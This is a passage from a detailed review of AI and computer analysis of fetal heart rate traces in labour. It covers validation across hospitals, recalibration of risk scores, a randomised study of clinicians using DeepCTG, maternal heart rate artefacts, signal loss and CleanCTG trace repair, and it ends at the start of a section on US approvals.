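The team first trained the network's convolutional layers to predict features of the trace known to be linked to acidaemia, which let the network also learn from recordings unsuitable for the main task. They then trained it on four centres and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each centre had served as the test centre. Each version of the network was therefore tested on a hospital whose data had not been used to build it. A final model trained on all five centres would still need to be tested at a sixth.

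For severe acidaemia, the AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 across centres. Varisco and colleagues give a slightly narrower range of 0.74 to 0.81, or 0.70 to 0.83 when the results for moderate cases are included. At a specificity of 85%, a model with an AUC of 0.74 would find about 45% of affected babies, and one with an AUC of 0.83 would find about 62%. A hospital joining the project could not know in advance which detection rate to expect.

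Some of the spread is probably due to chance. The centres averaged 93 severe cases each, and with that many, the AUCs of the best and worst of five centres would typically differ by about 0.07 even if the network worked equally well everywhere. The rest could come from differences in monitors, patients or cord blood testing practices. Still, five separate tests give a much better idea of likely performance than one, and the results are close to those of the Oxford network.

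A model's design can also suit one dataset better than another. In *Cross-Database Evaluation of Deep Learning Methods for Intrapartum Cardiotocography Classification*, Mendis, Karmakar and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to compare six networks on 9,887 private recordings and on CTU-UHB. A residual network did best on both datasets. Some of the networks did significantly better with the heart rate alone than with contractions added, whereas Google's model had done best with both signals. Removing babies with an intermediate pH from the training data did not significantly help any of the six. Mendis and colleagues argue that the field has lacked a standard procedure for comparing networks, so a new one can look better than an old one because its developers prepared the data differently.

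### Labels, timing and subgroups in Google's study

Even within one dataset, the labels, time of recording or mix of patients can differ from those a network was trained on. Chiou, Young-Lin and colleagues (2025) studied all three changes for Google in *Development and Evaluation of ML Models for Cardiotocography Interpretation*.

In one study, models gave more consistent results with cord pH as the label than with Apgar scores, possibly because a network trained on Apgar scores learns one hospital's scoring habits. The number of low Apgar scores in the CTU-UHB database is also uncertain. Chudáček and colleagues list 50 babies with a score below 7 at five minutes, but Zhou and colleagues count 19.

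Chiou and colleagues also examined how a shift in the timing of recordings affects performance, which is a concern for any model trained on the end of labour. CTU-UHB allows only a limited test of this because its recordings start no more than 90 minutes before birth, so a model could do well across that whole period and still fail earlier in labour.

The study examined the trade-off between overall performance and fairness across subgroups. A model can have the same AUC in two groups of women but, with a single threshold, produce more false alarms in one group if its scores run higher for reasons unrelated to oxygen. Using a separate threshold for each group could even out the false alarms but might miss more affected babies in one group.

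The Czech dataset is too small to measure such differences well. It includes 46 caesareans, 40 mothers over 36, 37 women with diabetes and 17 babies who were small for their age. Asiedu and Young-Lin kept about a tenth of the recordings for testing, and a random tenth would contain about four or five births from each of the first three groups and about two small babies. Most of these groups would probably have no baby with a pH below 7.05, so sensitivity couldn't be calculated for them. Even if a group had four affected babies and the model found three, the model's true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The dataset also doesn't record ethnicity, so it can't show whether false alarms would add to the existing differences in caesarean rates between groups of American women.

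Measuring a sensitivity of about 70% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 affected babies, or about 6,200 births in each subgroup at the Pennsylvania base rate. Park and colleagues had enough data in Korea for more precise subgroup results, but those results measure the model's agreement with obstetricians.

### What a sound external test should report

In a convincing test, the developers fix the model's weights, signal cleaning method and alert threshold before anyone looks at the new hospital's outcomes. The test includes every eligible labour in a set period, and the report states how many labours the team excluded and why. Leaving out poor signals, caesareans or babies with a borderline pH makes the model look better than it will perform on the ward.

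A report on a test at another hospital should give the pH cut-off, the number of affected babies and the local base rate. It should also give sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the fixed threshold, each with a confidence interval. The AUC is useful but can't replace these figures. If the software will score a trace repeatedly, the team should count an unaffected baby as a false alarm if the model flags it at any point in labour, and should report how long before birth the model first flagged the affected babies.

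Calibration needs its own check, because a model can rank babies correctly at a new hospital and still give the wrong risks. If only the base rate differs, the correction is simple. A model trained at a base rate of $\pi_0$ gives a risk of $r$, and the corrected risk $r'$ at a hospital with a base rate of $\pi_1$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

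For example, a model that was well calibrated on CTU-UHB might estimate a baby's risk of a pH below 7.05 at 30%. At the Pennsylvania base rate, the same trace would mean a risk of about 7%. A midwife who saw the uncorrected figure would overestimate the risk more than fourfold.

Hospitals usually differ in more than the base rate, so statisticians often fit two numbers to local births:

$$\log\frac{r'}{1-r'} = a + b\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

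Here $a$ raises or lowers all the risks, and $b$ makes them more or less extreme. As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration keeps the babies in the same order of risk and leaves the AUC unchanged, so it can't improve a poor ranking. Improving the ranking takes extra training, as in the Pennsylvania test. Both methods use local outcomes, so the hospital must check the adjusted model on a separate set of births, and the report should give results before and after the adjustment.

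Testing a model locally takes time even at a large hospital. With 5,000 monitored births a year and a base rate of 1.3%, about 65 babies would have a cord blood pH below 7.05 each year. The hospital would need more than a year of births to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, and a separate group for any recalibration or extra training. It would also have to test cord blood after nearly every birth, because selective testing like that at Cedars-Sinai would inflate both the local base rate and the PPV.

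## Clinicians reading traces with and without computer help

Most of this software is meant to support decisions by midwives and doctors, so its value depends on how much it improves their reading of traces. Imane Ben M'Barek, Badr Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026), in *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, tested this with 211 clinicians from 23 countries. The clinicians predicted acidaemia correctly 61.4% of the time with computer help and 54.0% without it. The algorithm alone was right about 71% of the time, judging from the published figures.

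### How the experiment worked

The participants were 54 midwives, 74 obstetrician-gynaecologists and 83 residents (doctors in specialist training), who volunteered through a website between January 2024 and March 2025. They read up to 100 recordings from CTU-UHB, the open Czech dataset. Half of the recordings came from babies with a cord pH below 7.15. Participants saw the last 45 minutes of each recording before birth and the baby's sex, gestational age and birth weight. They then predicted whether the pH was normal or below 7.15, and the website told them whether they were right.

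For each reader, the website randomly chose two-thirds of the recordings to show with the algorithm's analysis. The researchers gave help on most recordings so that readers could learn to use it. Every reader worked both with and without help, and every recording appeared both ways, so differences in skill or difficulty are unlikely to explain the gain. However, readers knew when they had help, and some may have tried less hard when they didn't.

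The 211 participants made 8,219 readings in total. Half of them read 19 recordings or fewer, while more than a quarter read all 100 and so supplied nearly two-thirds of the readings.

### What the algorithm showed the readers

Despite its name, DeepCTG 1.0 is not a deep network. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_3+\beta_4x_4)}}$$

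The four measurements $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the lowest and highest values of the baseline, the total area of accelerations and the total area of decelerations, all from the last 30 minutes of trace. The developers started with 25 features. *DeepCTG® 1.0* reports that a model with all 25 had an AUC of 0.793 on the births used to train it but 0.750 on other births. The four-feature model had a slightly higher AUC on the other births, 0.757, so the extra features had mostly improved the larger model's fit to its training data.

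DeepCTG 1.0 is a simple model, but it can compete with experts. Nine Czech obstetricians had earlier predicted the outcomes of the CTU-UHB births from the traces. Their majority verdict detected about 45% of babies with a pH below 7.15 and flagged about 25% of the others. At the same sensitivity, DeepCTG 1.0 flagged 12% of the others.

In the reader study, the screen showed the estimated risk as a percentage and as a low (below 30%), moderate (30–80%) or high (above 80%) band. It also showed how much each type of measurement contributed to that estimate, and marked the baseline, accelerations and decelerations on the trace. A reader could therefore improve by following the risk estimate or by seeing the decelerations more clearly. The study can't separate these two effects because everyone who had help saw all of this at once.

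### How much the help improved predictions

| | Without help (2,663 readings) | With help (5,556 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.0% (52.0–55.9) | 61.4% (60.1–62.7) |
| Sensitivity | 49.3% (46.5–52.0) | 61.7% (59.8–63.7) |
| Specificity | 58.7% (56.0–61.4) | 61.2% (59.4–63.0) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Almost all of the gain was in sensitivity. The small rise in specificity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), but computer help did not make readers flag noticeably more healthy babies. Midwives, obstetricians and residents all improved, as did clinicians with more than five years' experience and those with less.

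The intervals are too narrow because Ben M'Barek and colleagues treated every reading as independent, although each of the 100 recordings was read many times. A different set of 100 recordings could give a larger or smaller gain. Given the random assignment, a gain of 7.4 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Without help, readers did little better than chance (50%). Readers had done slightly better in an earlier survey on the same website, *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2024), in which 120 clinicians were right 58% of the time. The survey's abstract also gives their sensitivity as 58%, but this must be a mistake, since no professional group had a sensitivity above 56%. With equal numbers of affected and unaffected babies, a specificity of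 63% and a success rate of 58% imply a sensitivity of about 53%.

In the earlier survey, clinicians were right about 69% of babies with a pH below 7.05 and 66% of those above 7.20, but only 48% of those in between. The 7.15 cut-off falls within this middle range, so some of the errors involved babies whose pH was close to the cut-off.

### Whether readers agreed more

Ben M'Barek and colleagues also report that computer help made clinicians more consistent. They took each group's most common answer for each recording and compared the groups. With help, average agreement (kappa) rose by 0.18 between professions, 0.31 between countries and 0.23 between levels of experience. The standard deviation of individual success rates fell from 12.0% to 8.2%.

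Some of this improvement would have appeared even if the help had no effect. Readers had help for twice as many recordings, so their success rates with help were based on more readings and varied less by chance. If the spread between readers were entirely due to chance, the larger number of readings would reduce it from 12.0% to

$$12.0\%\times\sqrt{\frac{2663}{5556}}\approx 8.3\%$$

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Similarly, a group's most common answer is more stable when more people have voted, so agreement between groups would tend to rise too.

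Computer help probably made clinicians' readings more alike, because they all received the same advice and moved towards it. But the published figures overstate this effect, and they compare groups of clinicians, so they don't show how often two midwives on the same shift would agree about a trace.

### When readers and the algorithm disagreed

The paper's figures on disagreement contain an error that changes their meaning. Overall, readers disagreed with the algorithm in 34.6% of readings. The text puts the rate at 31.6% without help and 41.0% with it, which would mean that seeing the algorithm's prediction made readers less likely to agree with it. Those rates would give an overall figure of 38.0%. The reported total fits only if the two are the other way round:

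$$\frac{5556\times 0.316+2663\times 0.410}{8219}\approx 34.6\%$$

Readers therefore disagreed with the algorithm in 41.0% of readings without help and 31.6% with help. The algorithm was right in 68.9% of the disagreements without help and 66.6% with help. These last two figures appear to be matched to the right conditions, because they combine to give the reported overall 67.5%.

With only two possible answers, one side must be right whenever a reader and the algorithm disagree. If they disagree in a share $d$ of readings and the algorithm is right in a share $a$ of those, then

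$$\text{reader's success} = \text{algorithm's success} - d\,(2a-1)$$

This gives the algorithm a success rate of 69.5% on the recordings read without help and 71.9% on those read with it, or about 71% overall. The two rates should be similar, because the recordings were the same and only the random choice of readings differed. Using the disagreement rates as printed, the success rates would be 66% and 75%, which also suggests that the printed rates were swapped.

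The formula also shows that readers improved with help mainly because they disagreed with the algorithm less often. They were hardly better at choosing when to disagree: they were right in 33% of disagreements with help and 31% without it. A reader who always copied the algorithm would have done about ten percentage points better than the average reader with help.

The algorithm also did better than readers with computer help in most pH groups, but there was no significant difference in the most severely affected group, with a pH below 7.05.

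This comparison gives the algorithm some advantages. It needs only 30 minutes of trace, which the experiment provided, but clinicians normally also know how labour is progressing, whether the waters contain meconium and what the trace looked like hours earlier. The algorithm's developers had also validated it on CTU-UHB and used the dataset to train some versions of the model. It is unclear from the paper on the reader study which version the readers saw. Training on the same births would probably inflate the result only slightly, because a model with four features can't memorise much. Its AUC was 0.780 on training births and 0.757 on others.

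Clinicians sometimes read traces better than software does. *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Miyata, Shibata and colleagues, 2025) compared a deep network with 34 obstetricians and 22 midwives on 489 traces from Fukuoka University Hospital in Japan. Babies counted as affected if they had a pH below 7.10 or a low Apgar score. The clinicians' AUC was 0.69. The network's was 0.52, close to guessing, although it had scored 0.95 in cross-validation during development. The clinicians and the network each detected seven of the 31 affected babies, but the network raised 83 false alarms and the clinicians 37.

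Miyata and colleagues combined the human and computer scores afterwards, so nobody in the Japanese study read a trace with the network's help. Adding the scores gave an AUC of 0.64, lower than the clinicians' own. Multiplying them cut the false alarms to nine but found only three affected babies, because both scores had to be fairly high to raise an alarm. Combining scores this way can show whether two sets of predictions complement each other, but not how a midwife will respond to a warning. Pardasani and colleagues compared GE's algorithm with nurses, but they also did not test nurses using the algorithm.

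### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A clinician over-relies on software by accepting wrong advice and under-relies on it by rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is often called automation bias. Researchers can measure either only if they know what the clinician would have decided without the advice. The corrected disagreement figures make this possible for the DeepCTG study.

| | Readers right without help | Readers right with help |
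|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right (about 71% of readings) | 59% | 71% |
| Algorithm wrong (about 29% of readings) | 42% | 38% |

When the algorithm was right, its help raised the readers' success rate by about 11 percentage points, but 29% of their answers were still wrong even though the algorithm had effectively shown them the correct one. When the algorithm was wrong, its help lowered their success rate by about four points. This could be mild over-reliance, but it could also be chance, because all of the algorithm's errors came from the same 30 or so recordings.

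In every 100 readings, clinicians gained about eight correct answers with computer help and lost about one. Under-reliance was the larger problem in this experiment, and the way the screen presented the risk may partly explain it. The researchers counted any probability above 50% as a prediction of acidaemia, but a reader who saw "55%, moderate" could reasonably have taken it as uncertain and answered "normal".

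Ben M'Barek and colleagues point to studies in other areas of medicine in which AI alone did better than clinicians using it, which suggests that doctors undervalue its advice or stick to their first impression. Feedback may also have affected participants' trust in the algorithm. After every case, they learned whether their own answer was correct, so they could work out when the algorithm had been wrong. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes avoid it even when it outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

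Interviews with potential users suggest similar caution. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned version of OxSys, the Oxford program. The clinicians wanted proof that it was accurate and improved outcomes, and details of the births its developers had used to test it. Many would have preferred a single risk score that also took account of the mother's condition and the progress of labour. They expected to keep the final decision, partly for legal reasons; one obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" None had used the system, and Dlugatch and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes may change once such tools are in use.

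Over-reliance was much stronger in a study of fetal ultrasound. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, asked 13 American physicians to look for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 still images, once without software and again at least four weeks later with it. Their sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. But when the software missed an abnormality, the physicians also missed it in 70% of cases, and when it raised a false alarm, they agreed with it in 76%.

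The physicians would have made some of these shared errors anyway, so not all of them are over-reliance. Without help, they missed 46% of abnormalities, and the ones the software missed may have been especially hard to see. The false alarms are stronger evidence of over-reliance, since physicians reading alone wrongly reported an abnormality in only about 19% of normal images. This software was right in 88% of cases, which may explain why physicians were more willing to follow it than the DeepCTG readers were to follow DeepCTG. If so, making a CTG program more accurate could reduce under-reliance but make its remaining errors harder to catch. The company that makes the ultrasound software ran the study, so an independent test would be valuable.

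Reviews of AI in obstetrics raise the same concern about CTG, but they provide no measurements from labour wards. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* lists CTG interpretation among the tasks at risk of automation bias and recommends training clinicians to question the output. Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, warn that exaggerated performance claims can lead to clinical errors, and that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise. In trace reading, a hospital that believed an AUC of 0.98 would have little reason to question an alert, and a midwife who rarely read traces unaided would be less able to tell if the alert was wrong.

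Clinicians can trust a monitor too much even when it does not use AI. In *Tending to the machine*, a study of Australian women's experiences of monitoring, one woman said that a midwife relied on the monitor and told her she was not having contractions. Another midwife then felt the contractions by hand.

### What the gain would mean on a ward

Half of the babies in the reader study had a pH below 7.15, compared with about 11.5% in INFANT. If the readers' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at the INFANT rate, the results for 10,000 labours would be as follows.

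| | Affected babies found (of 1,150) | Affected babies missed | Unaffected babies flagged (of 8,850) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 567 | 583 | 3,655 | 13% |
| With help | 710 | 440 | 3,434 | 17% |

With computer help, clinicians would find 143 more affected babies without raising more false alarms, but five out of six warnings would still be false. Without help, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct, is barely above the 11.5% expected from random flagging.

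In practice, clinicians probably wouldn't flag 40% of healthy babies. The website's feedback would have taught participants that about half the recordings came from acidaemic babies, which encouraged them to predict acidaemia often. On a ward, where most babies are well, they would predict it less often, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer of the acidaemic babies. The benefit of computer help could also differ.

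The displayed percentages would be too high on a ward, like the Oxford network's scores, because the developers gave affected and unaffected babies equal weight in training. If the model is well calibrated for equal numbers of each, a displayed risk of 50% would mean an actual risk of 11.5% at INFANT's base rate, and 80%, the start of the "high" band, would mean about 34%.

Other features of the experiment also made it unlike a labour ward:

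- Readers knew the baby's birth weight, which staff can only estimate during labour.
- As in the main Oxford test, every trace came from the end of labour.
- The researchers left out caesareans, because the time between the end of the trace and the birth was unknown.
- Participants could take as long as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. A midwife may have to interpret a trace while caring for a mother, and has less time to question the software's advice.

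Readers predicted a pH but did not have to decide how to act on it. Ben M'Barek and colleagues conclude that the software could improve detection without increasing the false positives that lead to unnecessary interventions. The stable specificity supports the claim about false positives, at least on these recordings, but the study did not measure interventions. Two of the researchers own shares in Genos Care, which helped to develop DeepCTG 1.0 but did not fund the study.

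### The earlier Omniview-SisPorto study

An older program had already produced an apparently larger gain. In *Access to computerised analysis of intrapartum cardiotocographs improves clinicians' prediction*, Costa, Santos and colleagues (2010) asked three experienced clinicians to estimate each baby's cord pH and five-minute Apgar score from 204 traces from a teaching hospital. A random 104 of the traces came with an analysis by Omniview-SisPorto 3.5, a version of the rule-based SisPorto system.

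| | Without analysis (100 traces) | With analysis (104 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| pH estimate within 0.10 | 46% (35–56) | 70% (61–79) |
| Apgar estimate within 1 point | 70% (61–79) | 81% (73–88) |
| Agreement on pH | 0.43 (0.21–0.60) | 0.70 (0.61–0.77) |
| Agreement on Apgar score | 0.43 (0.25–0.57) | 0.55 (0.38–0.68) |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how closely readers' numerical estimates match, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They are easier to interpret than the agreement results for DeepCTG 1.0 because the same three people read every trace. However, the traces read with and without computer analysis came from different babies, so one set may have been easier to read.

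Being within 0.10 of the true pH is also a generous standard, since an estimate of 7.14 would count as correct for a baby whose pH was 7.05. In INFANT, where the average pH was 7.24, guessing the average for every baby would have met this standard for roughly three-quarters of them. The babies in the 2010 study may have had a different range of pH values, but a success rate of 70% does not show that the clinicians could identify babies with a low pH.

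*Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis* describes a later trial of the program's alerts in real labours at five British hospitals. Like INFANT, the trial found no clear difference in metabolic acidosis.

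## Lost signals and the mother's heart rate

Clinicians and software can read a trace correctly and still be wrong about the baby, because the trace may have gaps or show someone else's heart rate. Patient Safety Learning's *MHRA Safety Roundup* (2026) records that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued a safety notice about wireless CTG systems in September 2026. These systems send sensor readings to the monitor by radio so that women can move around in labour. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Radiofrequency (RF) Safety Considerations for Wireless Cardiotocography (CTG) Monitoring Systems (DSI/2026/012)* (2026), an NHS library's summary of the notice, lists three risks the regulator identified: signal crossover, erroneous traces and signal dropouts.

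Crossover happens when a monitor receives the signal from another woman's sensor. NHS Scotland's *Wireless Cardiotocograph (CTG) monitoring* (2022) describes a monitor with a wired sensor that unexpectedly switched to wireless mode and printed the trace of a baby in the next room. Staff had set the two machines to different channels, but both had defaulted to the same radio frequency. It was not immediately obvious that the trace belonged to another baby, but nobody was harmed. NHS Scotland told maternity units to follow interim advice from NHS England and to report any further incidents.

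An erroneous trace shows the wrong heart rate, a dropout leaves a gap, and crossover records a different baby's heart. Gaps are the easiest of the three faults for software to detect. Crossover is probably the hardest, because the signal comes from a real fetal heart and may be clear. A program would then assess the wrong baby, with nothing in the signal to trigger a warning.

These risks could affect many women, because an earlier NICE guideline recommended offering wireless monitoring to every woman who needed continuous CTG. In *Suitability of equipment and technology used for continuous fetal heart rate monitoring*, English safety investigators at HSIB asked NICE to consider reviewing that recommendation.

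### How the mother's pulse gets onto the trace

Wired monitors can show the wrong heart rate too. An ultrasound sensor detects movement, including the pulsing of the mother's arteries. If the baby shifts out of the beam, or the baby's heart stops, the sensor may pick up the mother's pulse from her aorta or an artery in her pelvis, and the monitor then displays her heart rate as the baby's.

Sometimes the monitor counts each movement of the mother's artery twice, so a pulse of 80 beats per minute appears as 160, at the top of the normal range for a baby. MHRA's *Medical Device Alert* (2010) describes two births in which the trace showed about 160 and staff had earlier measured the mother's pulse at about 80. One baby was stillborn and the other needed extensive resuscitation. Investigators later suspected that both traces had shown double the mother's rate.

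The opposite error can occur when the baby's signal is weak. The monitor misses every other beat, so a healthy rate of 140 appears as 70. Staff may then rush to deliver a baby who is well.

A trace of the mother's heart rate can look like the baby's because her heart rate also varies and rises with effort. When she pushes, the trace may show what look like accelerations, which are normally a good sign. Software can also mistake her heart rate for the baby's. DeepCTG 1.0, for example, estimates risk from the baseline and the total area of accelerations and decelerations. If the trace showed a doubled maternal pulse with a normal-looking baseline and several rises, the model could give a low risk score while the baby was in serious trouble.

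In INFANT, the mother's heart rate caused 27% of the red alerts that one investigator reviewed. Staff could discover that these alarms were false by checking the baby. A falsely reassuring trace raises no alarm, so a count of alerts can't show how often such traces occur.

Oppenheimer, Colussi and colleagues (2026), in *The proportion of birth asphyxia associated with maternal heart rate artifact*, conclude that unrecognised maternal heart rate on the trace led to delays in more than a third of birth asphyxia cases, mainly while the mother was pushing. The medical records contained no sign that staff had noticed the error, and they documented the mother's pulse in only about a third of labours. Proving afterwards that a false trace caused a delay is hard, but the timing is plausible because pushing disturbs the sensor and raises the mother's heart rate.

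A Finnish study of almost 214,000 births also suggests that recording the mother's pulse is worthwhile. Medical Dialogues reports that external monitoring without a simultaneous recording of the mother's pulse was associated with more neonatal encephalopathy and acidaemia. The births took place between 2005 and 2023, and other aspects of care may have changed as hospitals bought newer monitors, so the association doesn't show how many injuries recording the pulse would prevent.

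### Checking whose heart it is

The MHRA's 2010 alert advised staff to confirm the baby's heartbeat with a Pinard stethoscope (a listening horn) or a hand-held Doppler device before starting CTG, after any change in a reassuring trace, and after a worrying trace appears to recover. The last check is especially important because a trace can appear to recover when the monitor switches from a struggling baby's heart rate to the mother's.

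The alert also suggested recording the mother's pulse continuously, using an electrocardiogram or a finger probe. Some monitors compare the mother's and baby's recorded heart rates and warn staff if they match. This comparison can miss a doubled rate, such as a mother's pulse of 80 recorded as a fetal heart rate of 160, but a midwife who can see both numbers may notice that one is twice the other.

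Two different readings can come from the same heart. MNSI's *Safety spotlight* (2025), from England's maternity safety investigators, describes a monitor that recorded the mother's pulse from a finger probe while its abdominal sensor had probably lost the baby's heartbeat and picked up the mother's instead. The finger probe's reading lagged by up to 12 seconds, so the screen showed two different values, which staff took as evidence of two separate hearts. A program that compared the readings second by second could make the same mistake unless it allowed for the delay.

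### Signal loss as a warning sign

Missing signal is associated with worse outcomes for babies. Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia*, analysed 36,792 labours at an Australian hospital. They classed the signal as poor if the fetal heart rate was missing more than 30% of the time or coincided with the mother's more than 1% of the time. After they adjusted for other differences, the odds of asphyxia were 47% higher with poor signal (95% CI 19% to 81%).

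*Fetal monitor signal loss warns of asphyxia risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a newer study in the *International Journal of Gynecology & Obstetrics* that also considered the type of sensor. The study covered 46,662 labours. Of the 32,242 in the main Australian group, 860 (2.7%) ended in sustained asphyxia. The researchers compared labours in which a scalp electrode lost more than 30% of its signal with labours in which ultrasound lost little. The odds of asphyxia were 3.1 times as high with the poor electrode signal under one method of adjustment, and 2.1 times as high under another. The estimated increase in risk was 2.27 percentage points, or one extra case for every 44 such births.

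This comparison varies both the sensor and the amount of signal lost. Staff often attach a scalp electrode because they are already worried or because ultrasound isn't working, so some of the extra risk may come from whatever led them to use it. Yesil also notes that swelling of the baby's scalp and very frequent contractions can disturb the electrode. Signal loss could therefore be a result of a difficult labour, a cause of delayed treatment, or both.

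Yesil recommends that developers give models the amount of missing signal as an input instead of removing it during data cleaning. This could improve predictions, but a model might learn one hospital's practices, such as when its staff use scalp electrodes, and perform worse at others. Missing signal is also a weak warning by itself, because even with the added risk, about 95% of the babies with a poor electrode signal would not have asphyxia.

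### What happens when studies leave out poor traces

The main deep learning studies handled poor signal differently. The Oxford team kept recordings with poor signal, so every baby in the test got a result. It used quality scores for the heart rate and replaced the contraction signal with zeros in the 76% of births where it was unusable. The Pennsylvania team excluded 47,645 of 124,777 recordings (38%) because 30% or more of the signal was missing in the final hour. The Korean team excluded data with gaps of more than a minute.

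Excluding poor recordings makes it easier to train a model, but the reported sensitivity then applies only to babies with a usable trace. Suppose that a ward lost 38% of its traces in the same way and that the Pennsylvania model gave no output for them. Among 10,000 labours with 130 acidaemic babies (a pH below 7.05), about 80 of the acidaemic babies would have a usable trace. At a sensitivity of 79%, the model would flag 63 of them. The other 50 would have no assessment, so the model would detect only

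$$\frac{63}{80+50}\approx 49\%$$

of the acidaemic babies on the ward. If acidaemia were also 47% more common when the signal was poor, in line with Karmakar and colleagues' estimate for asphyxia, there would be about 73 acidaemic babies without an assessment and the figure would fall to 41%.

The true loss on a ward may be smaller. An archive can include several recordings from one labour, and a midwife who sees a gap can move the sensor or attach a scalp electrode. But a test that includes only usable traces can't measure how often the software would fail to give an answer. A fairer test would include every labour and either report affected babies for whom the software gave no output separately or count them as missed.

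In a Strasbourg study, Roth (2026) found that almost all external recordings lost some signal and that losses became clinically significant during active pushing. Obesity and labour without an epidural were the only independent predictors of signal loss. A program that needs a clean trace would therefore tend to be least able to assess obese women, and anyone in the last part of labour, when the baby is under the most stress.

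Limits on missing data also don't screen out recordings of the mother's heart rate. A continuous recording of her pulse could pass the Pennsylvania and Korean limits and get a high Oxford quality score unless another check removed it.

### Repairing the trace

Software can try to repair a damaged trace instead of discarding it. *CleanCTG* (Wong, Albert and Jones, 2025) describes a network that first identifies the type of fault and then corrects it. The network examines one minute of heart rate at a time, with the surrounding ten minutes for context, and looks for five faults: halving, doubling, maternal heart rate, missing signal and isolated spikes. It multiplies halved readings by two and doubled readings by a half. For the other faults, separate networks estimate the baby's actual heart rate. A final step chooses between the repaired and original signals at each moment, so good stretches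 can stay unchanged.

To train the network, the team added artificial faults to 81,840 clean ten-minute stretches from Oxford recordings. This gave them 818,400 one-minute examples for which they knew the correct signal. CleanCTG detected the artificial faults almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), but so did the six other networks they tried (AUC 0.99 or 1.00).

CleanCTG did less well on real faults. On 10,190 minutes of recordings labelled by clinicians, its average AUC was 0.95, with a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 94.2%. For spikes, the AUC was only 0.77. The averages depend partly on very few examples, since only nine of the minutes contained halving and 23 contained doubling.

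Maternal heart rate appeared in 674 minutes (6.6%). If CleanCTG's average sensitivity and specificity applied to maternal heart rate, it would detect about 562 of these minutes and miss 112. It would also wrongly flag about 550 other minutes, so roughly half of its warnings would be false. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier network that detected 93.1% of maternal heart rate when it also received the mother's pulse, but only 69.9% without it. Measuring her pulse with a finger probe may therefore improve detection more than building a more elaborate network.

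The team could measure the accuracy of repairs only on artificial faults, because nobody knows the baby's true heart rate during a real one. On these, the average squared error was about a third of the next best method's. The hardest fault to repair was a recording of the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's, which is unsurprising because the original signal may contain nothing from the baby.

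A low average error does not guarantee a safe repair. When a network learns to minimise squared error, its best guess for a gap is the average of everything that could plausibly have happened there. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the baby's heart rate stayed at 140 during the gap and a 10% chance that it fell to 100. The guess with the lowest expected error is

$$0.9\times 140+0.1\times 100=136$$

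The repaired trace would show a harmless dip of 4 beats per minute in place of a possible deceleration of 40. The repair would be accurate on average, but would hide the deceleration in the babies who had one.

Wong and colleagues tested how repairing traces affects diagnosis by running the Dawes-Redman system on 933 one-hour recordings. This program checks traces taken during pregnancy against criteria for normality. In the table, sensitivity is the share of recordings not meeting the criteria among those from pregnancies with a bad outcome. The last three rows show other networks the team used for comparison.

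| Repair method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 80.7% | 18 minutes |
| CleanCTG | 40.9% | 82.7% | 12 minutes |
| U-Net | 35.0% | 82.4% | 14 minutes |
| TimesNet | 57.2% | 80.2% | 16 minutes |
| MLP autoencoder | 71.9% | 60.6% | 22 minutes |

CleanCTG shortened the median time to a decision by a third, but the average time by only about 10%, from 22.8 to 20.6 minutes. Sensitivity hardly changed. Repair can also do harm. After U-Net repaired the traces, about six more of every 100 recordings from affected pregnancies passed as normal. Wong and colleagues found that U-Net could introduce false accelerations, which would make a trace look healthier.

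The TimesNet result is harder to explain, and Wong and colleagues don't offer an explanation. TimesNet's repairs had more than three times CleanCTG's error on artificial faults, yet the Dawes-Redman system then identified 16 more of every 100 affected pregnancies at nearly the same specificity. This result may not be repeated in other recordings, but it suggests that accuracy on artificial faults is a poor guide to which repair helps most with diagnosis.

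CleanCTG occasionally misclassified a short acceleration as a spike and smoothed it away. According to Wong and colleagues, this delayed some decisions but didn't change them. In one example, CleanCTG preserved a real slowing of the baby's heart that could have been mistaken for the mother's pulse.

None of this shows that CleanCTG would be safe in labour. The recordings were made before labour, when decelerations are less common and the mother isn't pushing. The diagnostic test also left out any recording in which more than half of any minute was missing, so it excluded the longer gaps that most need repair. Wong and colleagues plan to test the network on labour wards. Until then, a program that repairs traces should mark every stretch it has replaced and keep the original visible. A midwife who sees a gap knows to check the baby, but she may not check if the software has filled the gap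 with a normal-looking heart rate.

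## Approval and use on labour wards

American hospitals can buy deep learning software that reads fetal heart rate traces. It is authorised to mark features such as decelerations, a much narrower task than predicting which babies will come to harm. Most of the evidence on its use compares births before and after a hospital installed it, but these hospitals usually changed other things at the same time.

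### What the American clearances cover

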